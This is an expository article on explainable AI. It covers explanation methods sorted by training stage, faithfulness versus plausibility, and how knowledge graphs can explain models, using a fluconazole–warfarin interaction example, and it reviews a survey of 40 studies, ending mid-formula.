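# Explainable AI before, during and after training, and what knowledge graphs add

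## Explainable AI, knowledge graphs and the stages of building a model

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways to help people understand what an AI model does or why it gave an output. It is needed because many models return only an answer. A pharmacist may see a warning about a prescription, or a bank customer a rejected loan application, without being told why. Some researchers supply reasons from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, such as "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9". A specialist can read and check these facts quite easily, but it is much harder to establish that they influenced the model's answer.

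### How a model comes to be a black box

To build a model that warns of dangerous drug combinations, developers might first collect data, perhaps a hundred thousand records of patients who took two drugs together, each noting whether the patient was harmed. They then choose the model's inputs, called features, which here are the names of the two drugs, their doses and the patient's age. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that its predictions move closer to the recorded outcomes. Once the model is in use, a doctor enters a new prescription, the model computes a risk score, and a score above some threshold triggers a warning. Explanation methods can be used before, during or after training.

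A model learns whatever patterns work on its training data. If most of the patients on the blood thinner warfarin were old and already ill, the model may treat the word "warfarin" as a danger sign regardless of the other drug. A shortcut like this can go unnoticed when the model's accuracy is high. In 2017 an image classifier turned out to be recognising horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures.

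A person can understand some models by reading them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on age shows what each extra year contributes. A small decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in many layers with a non-linear step between them, and a large one has billions of parameters. Individual parameters may not correspond to anything a pharmacist would recognise, such as "slows the breakdown of the other drug". Developers can print out every parameter and may still be unable to follow the computation, which is what people usually mean by a black-box model. The term also covers a model whose owner keeps its workings secret, even if they are simple.

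### Terms for explanations

A local explanation explains one output, such as why the model flagged a particular patient's prescription. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. For example, it might show that dose influences the model's decisions more than age does across all prescriptions.

Many explanations of either sort are feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. For one flagged prescription, the scores might be 0.5 for the presence of warfarin, 0.2 for the patient's age and −0.1 for a low dose.

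A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers train to imitate the black box, so that they can interpret the simpler model instead. They train it on the black box's own outputs, including any wrong ones. For example, a six-question decision tree could serve as a surrogate for the drug-warning network. If the tree and the network agree on 930 of 1,000 prescriptions, the tree's fidelity is 93%.

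Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of permutation feature importance, which randomly shuffles the values of one feature, such as the patients' ages, and measures how much worse the predictions become. A model-specific method depends on the internals of one type of model. Molnar's example is analyzing the features a neural network has learned.

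One widely used method, LIME, combines several of these ideas. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain a single prediction of any classifier. LIME generates variations on the input, here the same prescription with a different dose or age, and collects the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to those predictions:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

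Here z₁ to zₖ are the features of a variation and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. LIME keeps the formula sparse, so only a few weights are nonzero, and the features with large weights are considered important. The formula is therefore a surrogate only in the neighbourhood of one input, and its weights are feature attributions. In the original experiments, non-experts with LIME's explanations could tell which of two classifiers would do better in the real world.

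LIME samples the variations at random, however, so a second run on the same prescription can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME, and argued that they cast doubt on the explanation and therefore on the model. Even if the weights were stable, the pharmacist would have only a list of features, with no description of how the two drugs interact in the body. A knowledge graph can add that kind of information.

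### A graph of four facts

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each a single fact with a subject, a relation and an object. Four triples make up a small graph about two real drugs. Fluconazole treats fungal infections, warfarin slows blood clotting, and CYP2C9 is an enzyme that breaks down several drugs.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| fluconazole | inhibits | CYP2C9 |
| CYP2C9 | metabolises | warfarin |
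| warfarin | is a | anticoagulant |
| excess anticoagulant effect | causes | bleeding |

Many graphs come with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines their classes and relations. An ontology for this graph might specify that anticoagulants and antifungals are kinds of drug, and that "inhibits" always runs from a drug to an enzyme. A program can then infer facts that nobody entered, such as that warfarin is a drug, and catch nonsensical triples such as "bleeding inhibits warfarin".

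The pharmacology is sound, but the triples leave a good deal out. The US drug regulator, the FDA, classes fluconazole as a moderate inhibitor of CYP2C9, meaning that it raises the body's exposure to the most sensitive drugs broken down by that enzyme at least twofold but less than fivefold. The FDA classes warfarin as moderately sensitive. Warfarin is a mixture of two mirror-image forms, and according to Bryant Ranch Prepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2023), the prescribing information from a US repackager, CYP2C9 breaks down the more potent S-form while CYP1A2 and CYP3A4 break down the R-form. *Pharmacological Management of Oral and Esophageal Candidiasis*, a review of treatments for yeast infections, reports that the S-form is more than five times as potent as the R-form, so inhibiting CYP2C9 matters a great deal. The warfarin label carries a boxed warning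 of major or fatal bleeding.

The strength of the effect can vary between patients. FDA's *DIFLUCAN* (fluconazole) label describes a study in which 13 healthy men took a single dose of warfarin, once alone and once after two weeks on fluconazole. Their clotting-time response rose by an average of 7% with fluconazole, excluding one man whose response doubled. The label also reports bruising, nosebleeds and gastrointestinal bleeding among patients who took both drugs. According to the warfarin label, however, studies of antibiotics and antifungals in general have not found consistent effects on the level of warfarin in the blood.

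Timing may matter too. *Effects of changing the timing of warfarin administration in combination with fluconazole* describes a woman in her thirties who had taken fluconazole in the morning and warfarin in the evening. Her clotting time lengthened markedly when she switched to taking both in the morning. A plain triple uses the single word "inhibits" for all these cases and doesn't record the dose, the timing or the individual patient.

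### Reading a path as an explanation

Suppose the model flags fluconazole and warfarin as a dangerous pair. A path is a chain of triples that connects two entities, and the graph contains a short one between the two drugs:

fluconazole → inhibits → CYP2C9 → metabolises → warfarin

Together with the other two triples, this describes a mechanism a pharmacist can follow. Fluconazole blocks the enzyme that clears warfarin, so warfarin builds up, its effect on clotting becomes excessive and the patient may bleed. The pharmacist can look up each link separately. She also has some idea how to respond, by monitoring the patient's clotting and perhaps lowering the warfarin dose. The explanation carries over to other drugs too. Replacing fluconazole with the heart drug amiodarone, which the warfarin label also lists as a CYP2C9 inhibitor, leaves the structure of the path unchanged.

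The pharmacist drew part of that reading from her training, though. The graph has no triple for the fact that a drug builds up when something blocks its enzyme, and no link between "anticoagulant" and "excess anticoagulant effect". A patient looking at the same path might well be unable to fill in these gaps.

*K-Paths* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which reasons over graph paths to predict the severity or mechanism of a drug interaction. The graphs in such work are far larger than four triples. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes their advantage for this task to combining data on chemical composition, molecular structure, genes, proteins and diseases. It also lists efficient extraction of the key paths as a research priority. Even for these two drugs, a fuller graph would contain a second true path, because fluconazole also inhibits CYP3A4,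 which breaks down the weaker form of warfarin. A method that shows only one path would have to choose between them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Nothing so far shows that the model used the path. Training may have produced a model that flags nearly any prescription with warfarin in it. That model would flag warfarin with fluconazole too. The path through CYP2C9 would still be correct pharmacology and satisfy the pharmacist, but it would be the wrong explanation for why the warning appeared.

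*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on models that process language, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For the warfarin-flagging model, the path is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "the prescription contains warfarin" is faithful, and although most pharmacists would think it a poor reason, it is more useful to the developers because it exposes the fault.

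Truth about the world is distinct from both. If the graph contained a false triple and the model relied on it, a faithful explanation would have to repeat the falsehood. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject tests of faithfulness that compare explanations with human-written correct answers. Such answers reflect what the model should have done, but researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

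Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when they saw highlighted words and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its decisions. Their worst case is a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a model's reasons when it predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A prescriber who trusts the CYP2C9 path is in a similar position. The warning about fluconazole happens to be right, but the same model would raise a false alarm over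 a harmless companion drug and might miss a dangerous pair that does not include warfarin.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the model's inputs. In an erasure test, they remove the parts that the explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes, or remove the unimportant parts and check whether it stays the same. For the drug-warning model, they could replace fluconazole with a drug that neither inhibits CYP2C9 nor raises bleeding risk in some other way. If the warning stays, the path was not the reason for it. If the warning disappears, the explanation has passed this test, but the model may have reacted to some other difference between the two drugs.

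Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a high fidelity score supports an explanation's faithfulness only on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, but a surrogate can match a black box's outputs while reasoning differently. They consider a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. There is still no settled way to measure it. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

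Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these models has overemphasised plausibility, and suggests that training on human feedback may discourage faithful explanations. A language model could easily write "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, which metabolises warfarin" because medical texts often say so, even if it did not use that fact to produce its warning.

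A knowledge graph can make the test more direct, although the difficulty remains. If the developers trained the model without the graph, the model cannot have used the graph's path, though it may have learned the same pattern from patient records. If they gave it the graph as an input, it may still not have used the relevant part. They can test this by deleting the two triples that link fluconazole to warfarin, running the model again and checking whether the risk score changes.

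## Sorting methods into before, during and after training

Developers can delete two triples and run a model again only once they have a trained model. Earlier, they have other options, such as examining the patient records or choosing a type of model that people can read. One common scheme sorts explanation methods in this order, into those that act on the data before training, those built into the model, and those applied to the model after training. The scheme is easy to remember, but authors use the middle category in at least two senses, and there is some doubt about whether methods in the first category explain models at all.

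### The 2017 tutorial

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) sorted methods by whether researchers use them before, while or after building a model.

Before building a model, researchers can plot the data or look for groups in it. One of the tutorial's examples is MMD-critic, an algorithm that picks out typical data points, called prototypes, and data points that the prototypes represent poorly, called criticisms. Among the drug-warning records, a prototype might be an elderly patient on warfarin and an antibiotic, and a criticism might be a healthy 25-year-old on the same two drugs. The algorithm looks for prototypes that keep a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) small:

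MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(p, p′) − 2 × average k(x, p)

Here k measures how similar two records are, x and x′ are records from the full data, and p and p′ are prototypes. The value is small when the prototypes are distributed much like the data, and the formula does not involve a trained model.

Researchers building a new model can restrict it to a form that people can follow. The model might consist of rules, add up a separate curve for each feature, or justify a recommendation with similar past cases. A sparsity constraint sets most weights to zero. A monotonicity constraint lets the output move in only one direction as a feature increases, so that, for example, a higher warfarin dose cannot lower the risk score.

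Once a model is trained, researchers can change its input and see how the output changes, highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classification, or examine the network's hidden layers. They can also train a surrogate, which the tutorial calls a mimic model.

Kim and Doshi-Velez acknowledged the limits of these methods. They had the audience trace an input through a series of decision trees. The last tree had about twenty questions, and they asked whether anyone could explain its overall logic. For methods that change one input at a time, they gave an arithmetic example. Profit is the product of three numbers, which rise from 4, 1 and 3 to 5, 2 and 4, so profit rises by 28, from 12 to 40. Changing each number alone adds 3, 12 and 4, for a total of 19. The remaining 9 comes from the numbers changing together. Feature attribution has the same difficulty with drug interactions, since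 two drugs may be harmless separately but dangerous in combination.

Kim and Doshi-Velez also warned in the tutorial that its three categories could overlap and that its list of methods was incomplete. The field was young, and they wrote in their abstract that there was little consensus on what interpretable machine learning is. Later surveys often used the same categories without the warning.

### A table with exceptions

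Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, used the same three stages but called them pre-model, in-model and post-model. In their definition, pre-model techniques, such as descriptive statistics, data visualisation and clustering, are independent of the model because they apply only to the data. In-model interpretability concerns models that are inherently interpretable, with or without added constraints. Post-model interpretability comes from methods used after building the model.

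Carvalho and colleagues then matched the stages with two other common distinctions:

| Stage | Intrinsic or post hoc | Model-specific or model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-model | not applicable | not applicable |
| In-model | intrinsic | model-specific |
| Post-model | post hoc | model-agnostic |

The in-model row makes sense because reading a linear model's weights requires a model that has such weights. The post-model row describes methods like LIME, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. But Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. For instance, Grad-CAM is post hoc but model-specific, because it produces a heat map from the gradients inside an image-recognition network. Post hoc methods also work on models that are already interpretable, so a developer can run LIME on a linear model.

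Some methods in their own lists are harder to place. MMD-critic appears among the pre-model techniques and again, under the name "prototypes and criticisms", in a table of post hoc methods. Both entries are defensible because the algorithm can select prototypes from the raw records or from the records that a trained model has flagged. Tree regularisation is listed as post hoc even though it adds a penalty during training that favours networks a small decision tree can imitate. The table is therefore a rule of thumb about typical methods, and a method's stage does not determine what access to the model it needs.

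### Other ways to divide the field

Many authors leave out the data stage and divide explanations into two types. Explanations are ante-hoc if developers design the model to be explainable and post-hoc if they explain it after training. However, the meanings of these terms vary between papers. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) uses "ante-hoc" for pre-modelling and "contemporaneous" for models that are explainable by design. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) uses "pre-hoc" for anything before or during training.

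Stage is also only one of the things an author might sort by. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches:

| Approach | What it sorts by | Whom Speith thinks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | how the method extracts information, such as by perturbing inputs | people developing new methods |
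| Result-based | what the method produces, such as importance scores, surrogates or examples | people choosing a method for an application |
| Conceptual | several separate dimensions, chiefly stage, scope and applicability to different models | people who want an overview of the field |
| Mixed | stage and applicability first, then elements of the other approaches | newcomers |

Speith nevertheless advises caution about mixed taxonomies. Their diagrams usually end in four boxes that look like alternatives: explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME could plausibly go in all four, since it fits a simple model, scores features, can highlight parts of an image and explains a single prediction. Papers also classify particular methods differently. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both score the inputs to a neural network, but one paper classes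 DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while another does the reverse. Speith proposes keeping the separate dimensions, adding functioning, result and output format, and letting a method have several labels on one dimension. His taxonomy has only two stages, ante-hoc and post-hoc.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in reviewing over 100 studies of AI that analyses tissue images. They classify each method by stage (intrinsic or post hoc), type (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope (from local to global). Most methods in their field are post hoc, model-specific and local, so the exception to Carvalho and colleagues' table is the usual case in pathology.

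Innani and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the axes independent. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023), a survey of more than 50 earlier surveys, treats transparent or self-explaining models as always model-specific, and Carvalho and colleagues agree. On that view, only three of the four combinations of stage and type can occur. Separate axes are still an improvement because they make room for the combination missing from the 2019 table.

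Some surveys divide the in-model category further. Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish intrinsically interpretable models from blended models, which are partly readable and partly opaque, and from self-explaining models, which produce an explanation as an extra output. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separate inherently interpretable models from ante-hoc ones. Inherently interpretable models, such as linear models and small decision trees, need no modification to be interpretable. Ante-hoc models become explainable through deliberate changes to their design or training, and Mumuni and Mumuni note that these changes can reduce accuracy.

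A more radical proposal sorts explanations by how much they tell people about the model. Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the three-stage scheme does not address what it means to understand a model. Jaime Cardoso is an author of both this paper and the 2019 survey. The new scheme adapts the "ladder of causality" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

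- Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where x occurred. An example is how often the model issues a warning when a prescription contains fluconazole.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y after someone sets x and then observes z. A researcher might add fluconazole to a prescription and see whether the warning appears.
- A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. It answers whether a patient who received a warning would have received it without fluconazole.

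In the version of the ladder for explanations, heat maps and plots of the data are on the lowest rung. They can show where something relevant is but not why it matters. LIME is higher because it intervenes on the input, much as an erasure test does. The top rung requires a complete understanding of the causal relationships inside the network, which Neto and colleagues present as the goal of the field. They applied the ladder to 81 papers on biometrics, such as face recognition.

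The ladder suits the question of faithfulness better than a timeline does, because it is based on the evidence that connects an explanation to the model. It is less tidy for classifying methods, since Neto and colleagues say that movement between rungs is continuous and that most applications lie between the first and the second. They also object that the three-stage scheme omits several methods that bring expert knowledge into training. The gap seems to be in earlier lists of examples rather than in the scheme itself, since *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) places such methods in the design stage, including the merging of knowledge graphs with neural networks.

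In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) goes further and describes an explanation as a workflow. Interpreting the data, the model and the output are roles within it, and one method can perform several of them. This suits hybrids, such as a method that uses feature attributions to search for the change that would reverse a decision. An ordinary taxonomy can give such a method several valid labels, but the labels do not show which step came first or what it assumed. But Zhong's description of a method is much longer than a label, and Zhong points out that it does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

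### Five methods as a test

Five fairly ordinary methods show where sorting by stage works and where it needs more information.

| Method | Three-stage scheme | Two-way scheme | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot of patients' ages and doses | pre-model | no place | involves no model |
| Decision tree with five questions | in-model | ante-hoc | becomes post-model as a surrogate |
| LIME's weights for one prediction | post-model | post-hoc | some models supply such weights themselves |
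| Small model distilled from a large one | post-model or in-model | either | depends on which model makes the predictions |
| Model that predicts named concepts first | in-model | ante-hoc | developers can add the concepts to a trained model |

The same decision tree can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) excludes interpretable models that make the predictions themselves but includes trees and rules that serve as surrogates for a black box.

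Feature attributions are a type of result that can come from more than one stage. LIME calculates its weights after training, while a linear model's weights are part of the model. Innani and colleagues also count attention weights as intrinsic. Some networks compute these numbers while making a prediction and use them to determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. A Grad-CAM heat map may look much like a map of attention weights to a pathologist, but a separate procedure generates it afterwards.

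Researchers disagree most about where to place distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate a complex one. Kim and Doshi-Velez place it after model building, and Carvalho and colleagues call it post hoc. Neto and colleagues call it a post-model approach that closely resembles in-model ones. Kong and colleagues put it in the design stage, as a constraint that produces a simpler model.

Most of this disagreement disappears once it is clear which model needs explaining. Suppose a hospital trains a small tree to imitate its drug-warning network. If the network continues to issue the warnings, the tree is a surrogate, and its fidelity matters because the tree wrongly explains every case where its output differs from the network's. If the hospital retires the network and issues warnings from the tree, reading the tree explains the warnings directly. Its fidelity to the old network may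 still affect how accurate the warnings are, but not whether the explanation is faithful. Distillation can also produce a smaller neural network that is about as hard to read as the original.

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and computes its output from those alone. For example, it might estimate the number of dividing cells and the density of glands in a tissue image, then use only those estimates to compute a tumour grade. A pathologist can check the estimates against the image, but only the last part of the computation is readable, because how the network gets from pixels to a count of dividing cells is still opaque. Schwalbe and Finzel describe a variant, Semantic Bottleneck Networks, in which researchers insert a layer with one dimension per concept into a trained network and retrain parts of it. This work begins after training but produces a different model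 with the concepts built in, so calling it post-model would be misleading if that term means leaving the trained model unchanged.

### Two meanings of "in-model"

In-model methods are usually defined as those where the model is interpretable by design, although the word "during" suggests that they do something while the model is training. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) defines its "during modelling" category as the development of inherently explainable models. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) instead includes any adjustment to a model's architecture or to the objective that training optimises.

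These definitions agree on a concept bottleneck model, which has a readable layer by design and usually learns it from concept labels during training. They can give different answers for other methods:

- A small decision tree is interpretable by design, but ordinary training produces it without any step devoted to explanation. A pharmacist could also write one by hand, with no training at all.
- A sparsity penalty changes the training of a large network, and Neto and colleagues count such penalties as in-model. The network may still be unreadable afterwards. Kim and Doshi-Velez cite the warning that a sparse model is not necessarily an interpretable one.
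- Kong and colleagues describe work by Yau and colleagues on agents that learn by trial and error. The researchers collect information for explanations while the agent is training. This happens during training in the most literal sense, but it does not make the agent's policy readable by design.

The ambiguity carries over into work on knowledge graphs. *Knowledge Graphs* (2025) defines in-modelling explainability both as a focus on the model's inner workings and as the use of graphs to generate explanations during training. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the "inner workings" definition, then adapts the term to mean adding privacy protection to training. A claim that a system is "in-model" is therefore hard to assess until its developers say whether they changed the training, the structure or both, and what a person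 can read as a result.

### Whether a pre-model method explains a model

The pre-model category has a different problem. Its methods are easy to recognise, but they may not be explanations of a model.

The first argument for pre-modelling methods is that they can prevent problems. Kim and Doshi-Velez open their tutorial with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors considered patients with asthma to be in particular danger and treated them aggressively, which would explain their better survival. A table of deaths with and without asthma, drawn up before training, would probably have revealed the odd pattern. Kong and colleagues defend pre-modelling work partly because it lets developers deal with biases and inconsistencies early.

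Data preparation also affects whether people can understand any later explanation. Carvalho and colleagues report that people can understand a model part by part only if its inputs are interpretable. If developers replaced dose and age with two mathematical mixtures of all the patient's measurements, even a linear model with two weights would mean little to a pharmacist. Mumuni and Mumuni add that routine preprocessing can change an input's meaning or units. Understandable features may therefore help a doctor more than a sophisticated explanation of obscure ones.

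Neto and colleagues argue the opposite, that pre-model approaches use no information about the model's inner mechanisms and so by definition cannot get past the lowest rung of the ladder. Schwalbe and Finzel's terminology supports this view, because the thing to be explained is usually a model, and no model exists before training.

A more serious problem, which Carvalho and colleagues note in their own survey, is that two models trained for the same task can make similar predictions from different features. One pneumonia model might rely on asthma while another relies on age and blood pressure. A plot of the training data is identical for both, so it cannot explain how they differ.

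Changing the definitions can preserve the before-training category. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* describes interpretability as insight into the data and explainability as insight into the model, so a data plot clearly counts as interpretability. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists "data-related explainability", which focuses on the dataset, as a main type of explainable AI. But one of its examples is tracing which data points most strongly shaped the model, which is possible only once a model exists. Carvalho and colleagues class influence functions, a method for this purpose, as post hoc. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) widens the category in a different way, by including data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Augmentation can change what a model learns, but it does not by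 itself show what the model has learned.

The objection holds if the question is why a particular model gave a particular output. A pre-model method can suggest a hypothesis, such as that the model treats asthma as protective, but testing it requires changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the trained model on the changed record. If the question is what any model trained on these records might learn, the table of deaths is a good answer, and developers have it early enough to act on it.

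### Who benefits from sorting by stage

The scheme is most useful to people building a system, because the stage determines what they can still change. Before training, they can correct the records or choose better features. While designing the model, they can accept a constraint that makes it easier to read. Once the model is trained, they can only examine it, unless they are willing to retrain it. Kong and colleagues adopt the three stages for this reason, to help engineers choose methods.

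Project planners may prefer a different division. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), which presents a template for planning high-risk AI systems, puts both ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation in the post-modelling stage. The template separates building a model from implementing its explanations so that teams can work on them in parallel, though the paper says the two are more closely linked when the explanation is ante-hoc. The separation looks awkward for a concept bottleneck model, since the team has to choose the concepts before it can train the model.

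Regulators tend to ask about things other than the stage at which a method acts. Sovrano and colleagues coded the explanation duties in the EU's AI Act by who receives the explanation, what it covers and when it is due, ex ante or ex post. These last two terms refer to the timing of the legal duty, not to the stage of training. Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation and instructions for use, and some people affected by a decision are entitled to a clear account of the AI's role in it. A readable model could help with both duties, as could a post-hoc method if its explanations were faithful enough.

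Scope probably matters more than stage to people affected by a decision. Speith reports the view that they are likely to want local explanations, to learn whether a decision discriminated against them, whereas regulators are more concerned with discrimination at large. The pharmacist with a warning on her screen also needs a local explanation. She can learn from the stage whether the explanation was part of the computation that produced the warning. Mumuni and Mumuni argue that ante-hoc methods improve faithfulness because their explanations are part of that computation. She would still need evidence from tests on the particular system, because a readable layer in a network does not guarantee that she can follow what happened before it.

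## The review of 40 studies that use knowledge graphs

A developer can use a knowledge graph to prepare the data, as part of the model, or to examine the model after training. In *Knowledge-graph-based explainable AI*, Rajabi and Etminani (2022) reviewed 40 studies and classed 24 as using the graph before the model, nine in it and eight after it, counting one study twice. These labels record where the graph entered each system, but the explanation often appeared elsewhere. This accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the high pre-model count and the doubts about whether pre-model methods explain models at all.

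### Choosing the studies

Rajabi and Etminani asked whether knowledge graphs can make AI systems explainable and interpretable. They split this into three questions: which kinds of model had used graphs for this purpose, where in the AI process they had used them, and how. Earlier surveys had discussed graphs and related technologies in explainable AI, but Rajabi and Etminani considered the "how and where" unanswered.

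They searched six databases and digital libraries, including Google Scholar, Scopus and IEEE Xplore, for papers whose title or abstract matched this expression:

(explainable) AND (artificial intelligence OR AI) AND (knowledge graph)

The papers had to be in English, date from 2018 to 2021 and focus on using a graph for explainability or interpretability. The search expression would miss a paper that called its model "interpretable" but never "explainable", or one that always wrote "ontology" instead of "knowledge graph". Rajabi and Etminani also checked the papers that their search results cited and the papers that cited those results, which may have turned up some of the missed papers.

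| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search of the six sources | 2,266 |
| Removal of duplicates, books, invalid records and papers not in English | 685 |
| Automatic filter for the other criteria | 450 |
| Both authors read the titles | 110 |
| Both authors read the abstracts | 40 |

Rajabi and Etminani left out studies of recommendation systems and of link prediction, which means predicting a fact that is missing from a graph. This probably affected the proportions they found, because in both areas a path through a graph is a natural explanation. For example, a streaming service might recommend a film because its director also made one that the customer liked, and that reason is a short path through a graph.

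The selection rules also make the answer to the overall question fairly predictable. The review included only papers that focused on using a graph for explainability, so all 40 are examples of researchers doing that. Their inclusion doesn't show that the explanations were good, and Rajabi and Etminani did not record whether or how each study evaluated them.

### Three stages by four uses

To describe how researchers used the graphs, Rajabi and Etminani distinguished four uses. The drug-warning model can illustrate them:

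- Building a graph could mean turning patient records or medical articles into triples.
- Extracting features could mean adding a column to the training data that records whether one drug inhibits an enzyme that breaks down the other.
- Extracting relations could mean finding the link between fluconazole and CYP2C9 in a medical text.
- Reasoning could mean inferring from existing triples that fluconazole may raise the level of warfarin in the blood.

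The review defines the stages much as Carvalho and colleagues do, but adds a knowledge graph. An in-model method uses the graph during training, and a post-model method uses it after training to give insight into what the model has learned, without changing the model.

Three stages and four uses make a grid of 12 cells. The examples below come from the review, in the cells where its text places them:

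| Stage | Building a graph | Extracting features | Extracting relations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-model | graph of drug reactions from medical articles | molecular features of drugs that cause a side effect | facts about genes and drug targets, to understand cancer drugs | none |
| In-model | a few studies, with no example in the text | image classifier that predicts the nodes of a graph | design rules for additive manufacturing | explanations of tax refunds |
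| Post-model | none | health misinformation detector | the same detector | rules that explain a text classifier |

Of the 40 studies, 60% were pre-model, 22.5% were in-model and 20% were post-model. Sixteen studies built a graph, 30 extracted features or relations, and 10 used a graph for reasoning. These add up to 56 uses, so the uses overlapped more than the stages did.

Healthcare accounted for 43% of the studies, compared with 7% each for education and finance. The medical applications included classifying diseases, predicting drug reactions, writing reports on medical images and deciding on reimbursements. Most of the models were neural networks. The largest groups were convolutional neural networks (23%), which are common in image recognition, "natural language processing" (20%) and deep neural networks (14.3%). This breakdown is of limited use because natural language processing is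 a field of research, not a type of model, and most convolutional networks are deep neural networks.

The four uses are also hard to separate. A program that builds a graph from medical articles must first extract entities and relations from them, so the same work could count as one use or three.

Both authors screened the titles and abstracts, but they then divided the 40 studies between them and each reviewed 20. No second reader checked the labels, so nobody can tell how often the two would have disagreed. Labelling two or three studies differently would noticeably change a category that contains only eight or nine.

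### The two empty cells

Rajabi and Etminani found no study that used a graph for reasoning in the pre-model stage, and took this to mean that reasoning usually comes after model development. They also found no study that built a graph for explanation after applying a model.

Both combinations are possible. Before training, developers could use an ontology to infer that every patient on warfarin is taking an anticoagulant, and add that fact to the records. After training, they could store the model's warnings as triples and look for patterns, such as a cluster of warnings around one enzyme.

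The two cells also may not be quite empty. One pre-model example is a graph of diseases that researchers built from the clinical data of thousands of patients and reasoned over with a decision tree. The same study seems to appear again among the post-model examples of reasoning. For the other cell, Rajabi and Etminani first report no graph building in the post-model stage, but then describe graph neural networks as prominent there in "feature extraction or KG construction". The two gaps may therefore reflect the labelling as much as what researchers had tried.

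### DETERRENT

*DETERRENT* (Cui, Seo and colleagues, 2020) describes a health misinformation detector that includes the graph as one of its parts, so the grid's post-model label appears to be wrong. A post-model method would use a graph to explain a detector that had already been trained.

They started from KnowLife, a public medical graph with 591,171 triples, and used ten of its relations. Six are positive, such as "heals" and "causes", and four are negative, such as "does not heal". They then linked each news article to the medical entities it mentions, and joined these links and the medical triples into one graph. The network represents every article and every entity in this graph as a list of numbers, which it updates from the lists of its neighbours:

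new hᵢ = σ( Σ αᵢⱼ Wᵣ hⱼ )

The sum runs over every neighbour j of the entity or article i. hⱼ is the neighbour's list, Wᵣ is a set of weights for the relation r between i and j, αᵢⱼ is an attention weight that determines how much neighbour j counts, and σ is a non-linear function. Training sets both kinds of weight. The network performed best with three rounds of updating, which let information reach an article from three links away.

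The article's updated list then helps decide which words in its text matter:

g′ = γg + (1 − γ)Wh

In this formula, h is the article's list, W is another set of learned weights, and g is a learned guide to important words that doesn't use the graph. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the graph counts. When γ is 1, the graph has no effect, and Cui and colleagues point out that the model is then just an ordinary text classifier.

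The medical triples also appear in the quantity that training minimises. One part of it measures wrong verdicts on articles. Another compares a positive triple with a negative one:

triple error = −ln s(m₊ − m₋)

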